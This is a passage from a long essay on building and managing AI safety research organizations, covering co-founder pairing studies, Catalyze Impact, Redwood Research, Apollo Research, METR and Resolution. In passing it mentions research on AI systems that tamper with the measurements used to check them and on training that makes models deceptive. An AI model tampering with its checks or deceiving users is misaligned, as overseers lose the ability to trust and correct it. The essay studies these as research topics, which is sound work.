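They also suggested that solo founders who succeed at crowdfunding have the broad skills that Lazear described. This makes the study much weaker evidence against pairing researchers with operators, because everyone in the sample had already raised money, which excluded many of the people who couldn't manage alone. The result applies best to the 10 researchers in the earlier example who can also manage, and suggests they may not need a co-founder. It gives almost no information about the other 90, who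 would start nothing without a partner.

#### Co-founding with strangers

Greenberg and Mollick later used data on more than 3,000 companies with Kickstarter campaigns to study founders who hadn't known each other. According to Gustafsson's *Unknown co-founders increase the risk of startup failure*, they found that teams with at least one stranger attracted almost 50% more backers, but were significantly less likely to deliver what they had promised and significantly more likely to have stopped operating. Many founders blamed the delays and failures on difficulty working together. The strangers also didn't bring more varied skills.

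Greenberg and Mollick's result seems to conflict with Wasserman's finding that relative strangers are more stable than friends. But Wasserman measured whether founders stayed, while Greenberg and Mollick measured whether the organization delivered and survived. A team of strangers can stay together and still miss its deadlines. The samples also differ. Wasserman studied technology startups with investors, while Greenberg and Mollick studied crowdfunded projects, nearly half of which were in the arts. Both results are consistent with the advice to choose a partner you have already worked with.

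#### Whether different skills help

*Entrepreneurial Team Composition Characteristics and New Venture Performance* (Jin, Madison and colleagues, 2017) pooled 55 samples from earlier studies, with 8,892 observations. Teams did better when their members had more experience and ability in total, when they had more members and when they were more varied. Total experience and ability had the strongest association with performance, and variety had the weakest. However, the measure of variety mixed differences in age and gender with differences in professional background, and only professional background matters for pairing a researcher with an operator. The study also excluded solo founders.

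*Team size, diversity and performance of new ventures and SMEs* (Levie and Vanino, 2018) examined different kinds of team diversity separately, using 266 measured relationships from 47 studies, 60% of which looked at high-tech firms. Its closest measure to a researcher paired with an operator is functional diversity, meaning that managers come from different functions such as engineering, finance or sales. Functional diversity had a medium-sized positive association with both sales and profits, the only two results that were consistent across studies.

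An alignment nonprofit has few sales and no profits, so its funder would care more about innovation. The evidence on innovation is confusing. Levie and Vanino found that functional diversity had a very small negative association with innovation across all the studies they pooled, but a medium positive one in high-tech firms. Their summary also gives a medium positive association for new ventures and for established small firms. Only seven studies looked at innovation, across all kinds of team characteristic, so a few of them could have changed the result.

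Whether a researcher should start out with an operator may depend on how new the work is. *How Strategy and Industry Should Shape Your Choice of Co-Founders* describes a study by Charles Eesley, David Hsu and Edward Roberts, who found that firms developing wholly new ideas gain less from diverse teams and do better with technically focused ones. A small group with an original alignment agenda is more like these firms than like a company trying to outsell its competitors. If the comparison holds, the group's second founder should perhaps be another researcher, and an operator could join later, when there are people to manage and events to run. A group that plans to grow to 30 researchers in a year would probably need an operator sooner.

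### How Catalyze Impact matches co-founders

Catalyze was designed largely for people who lack a partner. When it announced its plans, Catalyze Impact called the small number of AI safety organizations a bottleneck and promised to help participants find a co-founder with complementary skills. It looked for three kinds of applicant:

- technical people with experience of research or engineering and a good understanding of AI safety
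- operational or entrepreneurial generalists who knew about finance, law or staff, or had founded organizations before
- all-rounders with some of both

Catalyze required everyone to have a preliminary research agenda or be willing to work on someone else's. Generalists also needed a reasonable understanding of AI safety, which Catalyze defined as the equivalent of one of BlueDot Impact's introductory courses. Someone who has finished such a course can follow a conversation about AI control, but probably can't tell a promising control experiment from a weak one.

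The pilot tested partnerships in two phases. In November and December 2024, participants worked together online on small projects, which also developed their proposals for an organization. At the end, each participant decided whether to continue with the partner they had found, and Catalyze decided whether the two suited each other and the programme. Those who continued spent January in London, where they prepared to raise money, consulted mentors and kept testing whether they worked well together.

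The design follows the research fairly well. Strangers could become colleagues before they committed, and both they and Catalyze could easily end a bad match. But the joint projects lasted only a few weeks and were probably more pleasant than the work that divides founders, such as dismissing an employee or cutting a budget.

The results suggest that matching was harder than Catalyze Impact had hoped. When Catalyze introduced the 11 organizations from the pilot, it listed a single founder for seven and co-founders for four. Nine of the 16 founders (56%) had a partner. That is close to Catalyze's target of three in five, but Catalyze published the list too early to show whether the partnerships lasted the four months the target required. The list also leaves out any participants who launched nothing, and some of the nine may have known their partners before they applied.

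Few of the 11 look like a researcher paired with an operator. Wiser Human comes closest, with two founders who combined risk management with software engineering and AI safety research. AI Leadership Collective's two founders had worked in online safety and community building, and planned to run fellowships for employees of AI companies rather than a research group. One solo founder, Jacques Thibodeau, was raising money for three technical co-founders. He may have judged that his company needed more engineers before it needed a manager.

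Participants who ended up alone may have tried to find a partner and failed, or may have decided they didn't need one. Catalyze could ask them which, and the answer matters a great deal for m. Limited funding may also have discouraged pairs. Catalyze's donor network offers early nonprofit teams around $50,000 to $300,000. At $100,000 per person per year, the low end of Hobbhahn's range, $50,000 would support one founder for six months or two for three.

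### Where pairings go wrong

#### An operator who cannot judge research

An operator who has the final say will eventually have to choose between two research projects, or decide whether a senior researcher is making slow progress because the problem is hard or because the idea is bad. An operator who can't judge the work will tend to rely on more visible measures, such as the number of papers, funder interest or the speed of hiring. Lazear made the weaker skill the limit in his model for much the same reason.

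Oliver Habryka has a similar worry about whole organizations. In his comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports people who try to do good through evidence and reasoning, had gone many years without a leader who had research experience. He strongly wished it had had one. He also thought Open Philanthropy's work on building the field had suffered badly because the people responsible didn't understand AI well enough. He complained about MATS's staff as part of the same argument.

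Kidd said he knew less than Habryka about the Centre for Effective Altruism, but his first reaction was not that researchers should have led it. He also denied that Open Philanthropy lacked researchers and named several, including Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky. This doesn't quite answer Habryka's criticism, which was about the field-building work, because one team can make its decisions without the excellent researchers on another.

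Another commenter thought that leaders easily overestimate how much they achieve through other people, because those people tend to drift from the important problem to an easier one. They accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the hard parts of alignment. Kidd had described the change as a shift from theoretical to empirical research. Both descriptions could fit the same list of mentors, and choosing between them requires a view about which research matters. An operator without such a view would have to rely on other people's, as MATS does with its committee of experts.

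Kidd has an interest in this debate beyond MATS, since he wrote on Manifund that he also advises Catalyze. Habryka did not compare organizations led by researchers with similar ones led by other people. His examples were also mostly organizations that train, fund or support people, which often have no research lead. A research pairing always has one, and his objection applies only if the operator can overrule that person on research. Goodfire's formal structure carries this risk, but a chief scientist who could easily find another job has plenty of influence regardless.

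#### A researcher who overrules every plan

The opposite failure, in which the researcher overrides the operator, may be more common in alignment research because funders usually back the researcher. Suppose the partners agree to hire two engineers and finish one project by the summer. In March the researcher has a better idea, drops the project and wants to hire a theorist instead. The operator has to cancel the hiring, explain the change to the funder and reassure the staff. Once this has happened three or four times, the operator is responsible for a plan they can't control, and a good operator will leave.

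The researcher may be right to change plans each time, since abandoning weak work early is part of research vision. An operator who defends every plan would also do harm. The operator needs a rule about when plans can change. For instance, the partners might agree that the researcher can redirect people within a project at any time but can start or stop projects only at a quarterly review, unless both consent.

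A board could enforce such a rule if the researcher ignored it, but few boards would side with an operator against a researcher whose reputation attracted the funding. An outside chair, like LawZero's, makes it somewhat easier for a board to do so. A funder could also speak to the operator separately once or twice a year, since the partners are unlikely to mention the problem in a report they both sign.

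#### Partners who barely know each other

Matching programmes and headhunters often pair people who have never worked together. Because both want to reduce the risks from AI, they may assume they agree on much more. They may find out a year later that one wants to publish everything and the other is afraid of speeding up AI capabilities, or that one expects to sell a product and the other would rather shut down than sell one.

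A funder that recruits a security researcher in London and an operator in San Francisco could pay them to complete one small project together before offering them an organization to run. A nine-month pre-seed grant from Project Tailwind would be long enough, and recipients don't need to set up a legal entity, so the partners could separate without having to close one. The project would be a better test of the partnership if it included a decision they were likely to disagree about, such as whom to hire first or whether to publish a potentially risky result.

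## Researchers who learn to manage after founding

An operator can take over contracts, budgets and payroll, but researchers also need a manager who can judge the quality of their work. In a small alignment organization, that manager is usually the founder. Many founders have little or no experience managing people, so they learn while their team is growing.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023), Hobbhahn called excellent management hard but "doable" and thought the basic tips in management books were a reasonable start. He also said he knew many people who had never led research but could run an agenda for three to ten people. He warned that his own experience was very limited. Apollo had about seven staff at the time, and a founder's job changes a good deal once a team grows beyond that.

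### From five people to fifty

In an organization of about five people, the founder still does research. Managing mostly means deciding who works on what, meeting each person every week and telling them plainly when a piece of work isn't good enough. Many founders find it hardest to hand over a whole project, including the decisions, instead of a list of tasks. If a founder redoes a colleague's experiment, the result may be better, but the colleague will probably wait for instructions from then on.

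Smart Bear's *Advice for a first-time manager*, a reply to a startup manager with four employees, recommends giving up the role of hero, hiring people better than yourself for every position and getting out of their way. The founder of a research group can do this for engineering or events, but it is harder when choosing research directions, because people may have joined for the founder's judgement about those.

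Once an organization has about 15 people, the founder has to work through research managers. That means choosing them, judging them by how their people progress, and accepting decisions slightly worse than the founder would have made. The founder also has to write down things that everybody used to pick up in conversation, such as who may spend money and what happens when someone does poor work. Five people form 10 pairs, 15 people form 105, and 50 people form 1,225, so word of mouth stops working quite early.

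In an organization of 50 people, the founder manages people who manage other managers. Most news reaches the founder in summaries written by staff who want their own projects to look good, so the founder needs other sources of information, such as regular conversations with junior researchers and some of the raw results. The biggest decisions are who leads each department and how to divide money and computing power among the departments.

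The table gives invented but plausible figures for a founder who works 50 hours a week. Each direct report takes three of those hours, including the weekly meeting and time to read that person's work.

| Team size | Who reports to the founder | Hours on direct reports | Hours on hiring, money and outside contacts | Hours left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four researchers | 12 | 10 | 28 |
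| 15 | Three research managers and an operator | 12 | 20 | 18 |
| 50 | Three department heads and a head of operations | 12 | 30 | 8 |

If the founder of the 15-person team kept supervising everyone, the 14 reports would take 42 hours a week. With 20 hours of other work, the founder would work 62 hours before doing any research. Delegating frees the founder's time, but someone still has to do the supervising. At three hours a person, it takes 147 hours a week in the 50-person organization, nearly four full-time jobs. That organization has three department heads and nine research managers under them, so it needs a dozen people who can supervise researchers, while the 15-person team needs three. An organization that grows quickly therefore has to find or train managers quickly too.

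### Redwood Research

Redwood set out to pass through all these stages in about a year and a half. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025, Shlegeris and Greenblatt said the organization began its first big project in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. Its leaders planned to double the technical staff every six months, which would have taken six people to 48 in 18 months. Shlegeris said they had expected to get better than others quite quickly at managing large amounts of safety research.

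The team did double by January 2022. By the summer it had about 20 people, though many were interns or worked part-time. Around the time the team first doubled, the leaders split the research into two directions and ran a three-week machine-learning bootcamp for about 40 people. Redwood was also running Constellation, a research centre that several groups used.

Nate Thomas, a co-founder who was then chief executive, later called growing too fast Redwood's most important error. In his 2023 reply to a public critique of the organization, Thomas wrote that the growth had strained leaders who were relatively inexperienced in management and had contributed to an unexpectedly bad experience for some staff. He also blamed Redwood's low research output largely on its structure and on management practices that weren't solid enough. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had raised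 concerns with him several times. He had gone ahead with the growth because he feared that waiting until everything was clear would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute.

Thomas and Shlegeris now think Redwood hired before it knew what kind of research it wanted to do. Better management techniques wouldn't have solved this, because a manager can't divide up a project that nobody has worked out. Greenblatt, who joined during this period and is now one of Redwood's senior researchers, gave an example from 2023. Redwood added people to a project about AI systems that tamper with the measurements used to check on them, but unresolved conceptual questions were probably holding up the work. The added staff got less done than they might have and became less keen on Redwood, and its leaders became less keen on employing them.

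Redwood then shrank for about two years. Some people left because their internships ended, others because the leaders had lost faith in the interpretability research they had come to do. Shlegeris said that people usually left partly because they wanted to and partly because he wanted them to. He would tell a struggling researcher how they could test whether the job might still work out, and add that he wasn't confident it would. Greenblatt compared this to a performance improvement plan, the formal last chance that companies give weak performers.

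By the time Redwood wrote its first paper on AI control, in late 2023, it had four full-time staff and was considering closing so that its leaders could put control methods into practice inside AI companies. When staff asked how secure their jobs were, the leaders said not at all. The answer was honest, but it discouraged people from joining.

Shlegeris, who had been Redwood Research's chief technology officer, became chief executive when Thomas gave up the job. Redwood's *Nate Thomas* profile lists two years as chief executive, after which Thomas ran Constellation and chaired Redwood's board. Shlegeris inherited a much smaller team than the one Thomas had struggled with, and Redwood still describes his work as research and writing. Splitting off Constellation probably helped him, since a shared research centre requires a lot of management that has little to do with control research.

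Redwood also changed how it organized projects. The first control paper took an average of two or three people about four months. Greenblatt thinks it went fast because very few people owned the whole project. Shlegeris gave more credit to parallel work and to luck, since the coding problems they used turned out to be easy to study. Their follow-up, on AI agents that take many actions in a row, took 16 or 17 months. People came and went, several were inexperienced, and for a while only one person worked on it full-time.

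Shlegeris admitted that the follow-up also suffered because he had built a poor first version of the test environment. The environment caused many problems for the researchers, and the team didn't prioritize fixing it until later. But many of the people who worked on that paper now do productive research on control at Redwood, so the slow project may have trained them.

Redwood had 12 full-time staff in 2025 and planned to grow somewhat over the next six months. Some newer staff supervise MATS fellows while also writing or running small experiments. This gives them practice as managers, and a poor match lasts only as long as the fellow's temporary placement.

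Shlegeris still finds parts of a chief executive's job uncomfortable. He didn't feel confident enough to tell the Anthropic staff he would most like to hire that they should leave for Redwood. He was also reluctant to spend $1 million on a dataset when two weeks of a staff member's time might halve the price. Greenblatt was tempted to spend the money and save the time. He thought ordinary chief executives pitch far more confidently than the facts justify, and wondered how Redwood could recruit more aggressively while staying honest.

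Shlegeris also thinks that Redwood, when it was larger, would have worked much better with another experienced researcher. In its early years he had serious talks with Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind. He thought either could have helped direct junior staff and that Perez would have pushed for shorter projects. Greenblatt was less sure, because Perez knew less about running empirical research in 2022 than he does now.

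### Apollo Research

Apollo grew almost as fast as Redwood had planned to. In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) reported growing from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, doubling roughly every seven months. It had set up its internal processes first, and new staff could typically contribute to core projects within one or two weeks. Spending had stayed within 2% of the budget in the previous two quarters.

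Redwood and Apollo grew at such similar rates that speed alone probably doesn't explain why Redwood's growth went badly. Apollo had prepared more, had a chief operating officer from early on, and had decided to concentrate on AI systems that deceive their users. However, Apollo wrote its review after only one year, when it was also asking for donations. Redwood's leaders thought their first project was going well after about half a year, a judgment Shlegeris now considers premature. A review of Apollo's early growth written in 2028 might be less positive.

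Apollo's leaders did list several mistakes, and three of them concern management. Fundraising took much more of their time than they had expected and left less for research. It also made hiring harder, because they couldn't make firm offers quickly or match industry salaries, and some candidates took industry jobs instead. Fundraising is the "money" part of the 20 hours in the arithmetic above, and a founder can't easily delegate it to an operator because funders want to hear about the research.

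The leaders had also approved projects that were too broad. One team tried to develop an interpretability framework and a technique based on it from scratch in about nine months. The researchers couldn't easily check the parts separately, so it took longer than expected to learn whether the project was working. Another team wanted to show from start to finish how training could make a model deceptive. Apollo later narrowed that project to a small part of the original question, and said it would still try ambitious projects but narrow them sooner when they proved too hard.

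Apollo's third management mistake was relying on informal conversations with outside experts for the first nine months. By April 2024 it had three official advisers who regularly met its staff: Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo. The leaders said they had already noticed the benefits. Formal advisers help an inexperienced research manager because they follow a project long enough to notice when it is stuck, whereas an expert who hears about it once at a conference can only comment on the idea.

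Hobbhahn said he had also learned a lot from people who had already started organizations. Apollo wrote its own guides to hiring, management and the research process, which he offered to share with other founders under some conditions. Apollo also had a fiscal sponsor until the change of legal form it announced in January 2026, so for more than two and a half years it didn't have to run everything a legally independent organization needs.

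When Apollo Research had 15 staff, Hobbhahn was still doing some research. According to the review, he was leading one section of a paper with outside authors, a smaller commitment than running a project. Apollo now has a head of research and a chief operating officer, so Hobbhahn, the chief executive, no longer has to supervise every project himself.

### METR

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the testing organization METR, which grew out of a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Public information about her development as a manager is mainly job titles and advertisements, which show who worked with her but little about what she did badly.

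Emma Abele joined METR as chief of staff in March 2023. According to METR's *Emma Abele* profile, she took on increasing responsibility, especially for growing and managing the team, worked closely with Barnes on key decisions and became executive director. Her background was in fluid mechanics and education, and she didn't have long experience of running organizations, so she seems to have learned much of the job at METR.

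Filan (2024) introduced Barnes as co-founder and head of research in a July interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. By June 2025, 80,000 Hours was introducing her as founder and chief executive. METR's *Beth Barnes* profile also gives her that title and says she oversees a growing technical team. If the titles reflect what she did, Barnes concentrated on research while Abele handled much of the management, before she became chief executive. That would have let her learn to manage researchers before she had to run the whole organization.

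METR has since tried to recruit people to support its managers. It advertised for a *Head of People* whose job includes making sure that managers across the organization have what they need to excel at managing. Its *Head of Operations* advertisement describes a leadership team with a chief executive, a chief operating officer and a head of research. METR also advertised for a director of operations to lead about five people, and said it particularly needed someone with experience of managing teams. The director would run performance management and mentorship programmes for the whole organization.

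This is close to what Hobbhahn meant by making management a priority, since METR was prepared to pay people to improve its management. The job advertisements can't show whether METR filled the posts well or whether its managers improved.

### Testing whether organizations can learn to manage

Redwood's troubles fit Hobbhahn's claim that good management is mostly a question of priorities, because Thomas had put growth first. But almost any badly managed organization could say afterwards that it hadn't prioritized management enough, so cases like these can't refute the claim. A better test is to give management help to some organizations at random and compare them with the rest.

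Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues (2013) ran such a trial for *Does Management Matter?*, with 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month assessing the treatment and control plants and suggesting improvements, then another four months in the treatment plants helping managers carry out the suggestions. Most of the practices were ordinary, such as recording defects, tracking stock, maintaining machines regularly and making clear who was responsible for what.

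Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the others, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. The firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of them, and others didn't believe they would be profitable. This is a problem for Hobbhahn's version of the claim, because an organization that makes management a priority may still not know what it is doing wrong. The results do support the broader idea that organizations can learn.

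Bloom and colleagues also found that owners rarely trusted anyone outside the family to run a plant. An owner's number of male relatives predicted firm size better than management quality did. Alignment organizations, which fill many management jobs through personal connections, may limit their own growth in a similar way.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan, David McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) followed up on the firms nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still much better managed than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Firms often said they had dropped a practice because a manager had left or the directors lacked time. A founder who spends 20 hours a week on hiring and fundraising is also short of time, and alignment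 organizations can easily lose a good manager to a large AI developer.

The 17% figure is a poor guide to how much better management would help a research group. A mill can count defects every day, but a research group may need a year to find out that an idea is bad. The mills were also poorly managed to begin with, and an organization that already has weekly meetings and a budget has less to gain. The findings most likely to carry over seem to be that outsiders can teach basic practices quickly and that the practices fade when nobody is responsible for them.

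A trial with startups is closer to an alignment founder's situation. In *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (2019), Aaron Chatterji, Solène Delecourt, Sharique Hasan and colleagues randomly matched 100 founders of growing Indian technology companies with other founders who gave them advice. Some advisers managed people formally, with regular meetings, consistent goals and frequent feedback, while others were more informal. Two years later, companies whose founders had talked to a formal manager were 28% larger and 10 percentage points less likely to have failed than those whose founders had talked to an informal one.

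This is a large effect for so little advice. Founders with an MBA or startup accelerator experience didn't benefit, perhaps because they thought they already knew how to manage. Most alignment researchers have neither, so they might benefit. But the formal advisers may have differed from the informal ones in other ways that helped. Headcount and survival are also poor measures of success for an alignment nonprofit, which can stay the same size and do better research, or grow because a funder likes it.

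Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial on research groups. The evidence supports the view that founders can learn the ordinary parts of management, and that outside advice speeds this up. Neither trial tested whether founders can also learn to judge other people's research through a layer of managers.

### Help that shortens the learning

A coach meets a founder every week or two to talk through real decisions, such as how to tell a good researcher that their project has to end. Since the coach has no say over the founder's grants or job, the founder can admit mistakes they might hide from a funder or board. The startup trial supports this kind of help, although its advisers were fellow founders rather than professional coaches. A couple of hours a month is a small commitment compared with losing a researcher.

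A research manager saves the founder much more time. In this field, research managers usually meet each researcher regularly, help them plan, notice when they are stuck or unhappy, and give feedback on how they work. The founder or another research lead still decides which projects to pursue and whether the results are convincing.

Suppose 12 researchers each need three hours of supervision a week, and only one of those hours requires the founder's scientific judgement. A research manager could take over the other 24 hours, cutting the founder's supervision time from 36 hours a week to 12. However, the founder would lose some contact with the work and might hear of a problem a few weeks later.

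*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field has published about its hiring needs, concludes that research managers are particularly hard to find. It also argues that a great research manager needn't be a great researcher, and that some people who plan a research career could do more good by managing researchers. People who run organizations disagree about how much research background the job requires. Some think a strong project manager with no research background would struggle, while others think an experienced outsider can learn enough about the field in a few weeks. The answer probably depends on whether the manager also has to judge results.

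Many organizations cope with the shortage by hiring only people who need little management. The review describes how a lack of senior researchers makes these organizations extremely selective, so they look for candidates who can work independently from the start. This saves a founder a lot of supervision in the first year or two. But an organization that never hires junior researchers gives its staff no practice managing them, so it will have few internal candidates when it needs three research managers.

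An experienced head of operations can take over much of the founder's work in the table's fourth column, apart from conversations with funders. According to the review, an organization that can't fill this job may be unable to grow, while a good hire may let it add several more researchers. Candidates tend to be either junior people who care about AI safety or senior people who don't. Specialists in finance or law can often come from outside the field, but people who run programmes or look after staff usually need to know it well. An experienced manager from business may need a very long time to make the move.

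This seems to contradict Hobbhahn, who had stopped worrying about operations staff by 2023. But he was hiring for an organization of about seven people and had found plenty of good candidates for his needs. The review cites anecdotal reports that openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organization's expectations. So a founder who hires a capable junior when the organization has seven people may have to learn to manage while helping that person grow into a head of operations. Abele's career at METR suggests that this can work.

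### Researchers who manage out of duty

Many people in the field doubt that founders should try to become managers. They think strong researchers are often poor leaders who take the job because nobody else will. Some researchers have moved into management for this reason and learned the skills from outside courses and AI tools. Neel Nanda has made a similar point about grudging managers.

The habits that make someone a fast researcher can also make them difficult to work with. Greenblatt did much of the first control paper in very long notebooks of code whose parts he ran in a particular order. Shlegeris described the project's infrastructure as atrocious in many ways, but said this way of working suits Greenblatt because he can keep far more in his head than most people. It did little harm with two or three people on the project, but a team of 15 would need code that a newcomer could run,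 and someone willing to slow down and write it.

Even a founder who could become a good manager might be wasting their time. Suppose that supervising a researcher takes three hours of a 40-hour week, and that an hour of the founder's own research is worth v hours of that researcher's. Supervision pays off only if it raises the researcher's output by more than:

required gain = 3v / 40

If the founder is no better than the people they supervise, v is 1 and the required gain is 7.5%, which a decent manager can probably achieve. The required gain rises to 22.5% if the founder's hours are worth three times as much, and to 75% if they are worth ten times as much. At 75%, supervision makes sense only for people who would get little done alone. The case for giving the supervision to someone else is therefore stronger when the founder is better at research.

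However, this calculation includes only what the researcher produces now. A founder who supervises two junior researchers well may have two research leads three years later, and the field is short of those. Supervising them also shows the founder what the team can and can't do, which helps in choosing the next project.

The duty argument is also weaker for founders than for researchers whose colleagues pushed them into management, because founders can choose how large their organization becomes. Shlegeris could have hired a manager to run a large Redwood, or stepped aside for one, as founders of biotech companies sometimes do. He and Greenblatt kept it small while they worked out what it was good at, and he was still doing research when it had 12 people.

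## Putting several research agendas under one management

A researcher who doesn't want to run an organization can pursue an agenda at an existing one that somebody else runs. If one management team supports five research leads, the field needs only one competent management team for every five agendas.

In the earlier group of 1,000 people, 100 can set an agenda, and 10 of those can also run an organization if the two abilities are unrelated. If each of the 10 hosts four other research leads while pursuing their own agenda, the group can pursue 50 agendas. The table compares this arrangement with founders who work alone and with researchers who pair up with operators.

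| r | Founders alone | With pairing (m = 0.3) | Each complete founder hosts four other agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 31 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 37 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 56 | 100 |

The last figure is capped at 100 because only 100 people in the group can set an agenda. Hosting helps little when r is negative, since almost nobody can host. But a researcher paired with an operator can also host other people, and 31 such pairs would have room for all 100 agendas. All this assumes that every research lead is willing to join someone else's organization, and that five agendas are as easy to manage as one.

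### How Resolution works

The founders of Resolution, the nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving committed $160 million, designed it to house many agendas. Seven people launched it as Sequent in June 2026. They renamed it two weeks later because, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a former colleague had just started a company called Sequent.

Three of the seven came from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute: Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts. Irving was the institute's chief scientist. The other four came from Timaeus: Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. Timaeus applied singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment.

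Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that an AI system will behave well in situations its developers can't test. Its founders don't think any single approach is likely to provide them, so they plan to pursue several in parallel and hope that at least one succeeds. The first research areas, which Irving listed for 80,000 Hours, include learning theory, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check) and personas (the clusters of traits that a model picks up in training).

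Resolution will have what it calls a federated structure. A few research directors will all report to Irving but will largely decide what their teams study, how they work and whom they hire. The founders hope this will preserve the focus, strong leadership and easy coordination of small teams.

Irving's title is chief scientist, and the launch announcement named no chief executive. Holness-Tofts comes closest to having an operator's background. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* profile, he led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme at the institute, and before that built a headhunting tool that has led to more than 50 placements in AI safety and governance. Resolution therefore resembles a pairing of a researcher and an operator, but with several other research leads under the researcher.

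Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. A job listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives a much faster schedule, "60+ staff in six months", but an AI system wrote the listing's description and the figure may be wrong. If it is right, Resolution plans to grow even faster than Redwood's leaders once intended.

#### The $160 million and its conditions

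Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to researchers elsewhere. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, and the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the announcement in the week of 10 July and quoted Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, who called the grant the funder's biggest for technical AI safety so far.

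The condition makes this a staged grant, but the funder pays two thirds of the money in the first stage, when it has only seen the founders run their previous teams. Tying some of the rest to hiring also gives Resolution a reason to recruit quickly. Neither party appears to have published what counts as hiring success, so it isn't clear whether the condition depends on the number of staff or their quality.

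Salaries will use up much of the base. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* advertisement lists salaries of $236,000 to $930,000 a year, depending on seniority. Sixty staff earning an average of $400,000 would cost $72 million over three years, leaving $36 million of the base for computing power, offices and grants to others.

### What one management can share

Sharing security costs is the strongest practical argument for a large organization. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their best models from general release for long periods. A company willing to share such a model with outside researchers would probably first require expensive protection against theft. Five teams in one organization could split that cost, which five small nonprofits would each have to pay in full.

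Fundraising also takes less work. Unlike Apollo's leaders, a research director at Resolution doesn't have to approach funders. The funder saves staff time too, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on its work. A single $160 million decision replaces at least eight seed grants at the top of Project Tailwind's range.

Teams can also share software and know-how for using AI in research. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, which needs engineers and a lot of computing power. Irving thinks that what one team learns about automating theoretical work will often help the others, so even a few researchers in one area could achieve a lot. A three-person nonprofit could hardly afford to build the same tools.

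The founders' most distinctive argument is that separate organizations combine ideas too slowly. For example, one approach to scalable oversight trains two AI systems to debate each other so that a human judge can tell who is right. Game theory may show that honesty is the best strategy in such a debate, but this doesn't help if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy. Learning theory might show whether it does. Resolution argues that if superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, organizations that share ideas only every six months will get few chances to build on each other's work. In three years they would get about six, compared with about 150 for teams that talk every week.

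This argument is plausible, and the founders say that working together beforehand was a main reason for the merger. But researchers in different organizations can also talk every week, especially if they share an office. The notes *The structures of companies vs fields* compare Google's campuses and internal software with what AI safety groups share, such as the forum LessWrong and the workspaces Constellation, Lighthaven and Mox. Shared offices don't let anyone reassign staff, though. *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA*, an essay on the charities around effective altruism, says that managers in a sizeable organization can start a project quickly by moving people from existing teams. The essay also calls it odd that a handful of funders support so many small organizations.

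### What research directors still have to do

A research director with autonomy over culture and hiring has to choose people, supervise them and sometimes dismiss them. The federated structure therefore relieves research leads of contracts, security and most fundraising, but they still have to manage a team. At the earlier ratio of about one supervisor for every four people, an organization of 40 to 80 staff needs 10 to 20 people who can supervise researchers.

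Resolution seems to know this. Holness-Tofts offers to mentor trainees in a research operations team, and MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* page suggests projects including a management playbook for researchers new to leading teams and a better system for allocating computing power. A shared team can write such a playbook once for every director, whereas separate founders would each have to work out how to manage or find a coach. But the playbook is still advice for beginners, and it wouldn't have solved Redwood's early problem of hiring before the research was clear.

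Starting a team inside Resolution can require less of its leader than founding an organization. When the philosophy team advertised for staff, its agenda was still under development, and Resolution told applicants that early hires would help set its priorities. The team already had a research lead to interview candidates, and that lead had a budget and colleagues from the start. An independent founder would have had trouble raising money for a group with so little settled.

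Someone still has to judge whether a proposed research area is any good. Irving invited people whose area was missing from the list to pitch it, and told 80,000 Hours that Resolution would want to believe in them "to some extent, but not that much". A researcher who makes that pitch is in much the same position as a founder applying for a grant, except that the researcher has no second decision-maker inside Resolution to appeal to. A founder turned down by Coefficient Giving can still try the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

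### A team that joined with reservations

Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni have since joined Resolution to work on agent foundations, which tries to build a mathematical theory of minds that can learn, change themselves and deal with other minds. They aim to continue the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, according to Gillen's announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

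Five experienced people with an established agenda could have founded a new nonprofit. Gillen said one reason for joining was to try using AI to speed up their research, though he wasn't sure it would help much.

He had worried that Resolution's focus on automation might lead it to do research that improves AI capabilities, leaving less time to solve alignment. His best guess was that it would stick to making good use of existing models. Even so, he wrote that the team's decision to join was not "a moral or technical endorsement of all the other work happening at Resolution". He expects to disagree with other parts of the organization about priorities, and Resolution plans to publish some of these discussions.

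Gillen also thinks that his team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon. He generally thinks delaying or stopping the race to build it is more important than doing technical research. This is hard to reconcile with Resolution's argument for being large, which depends on a short deadline. Irving is closer to Gillen on slowing down. He told 80,000 Hours that the right time to do it was "now" or already past.

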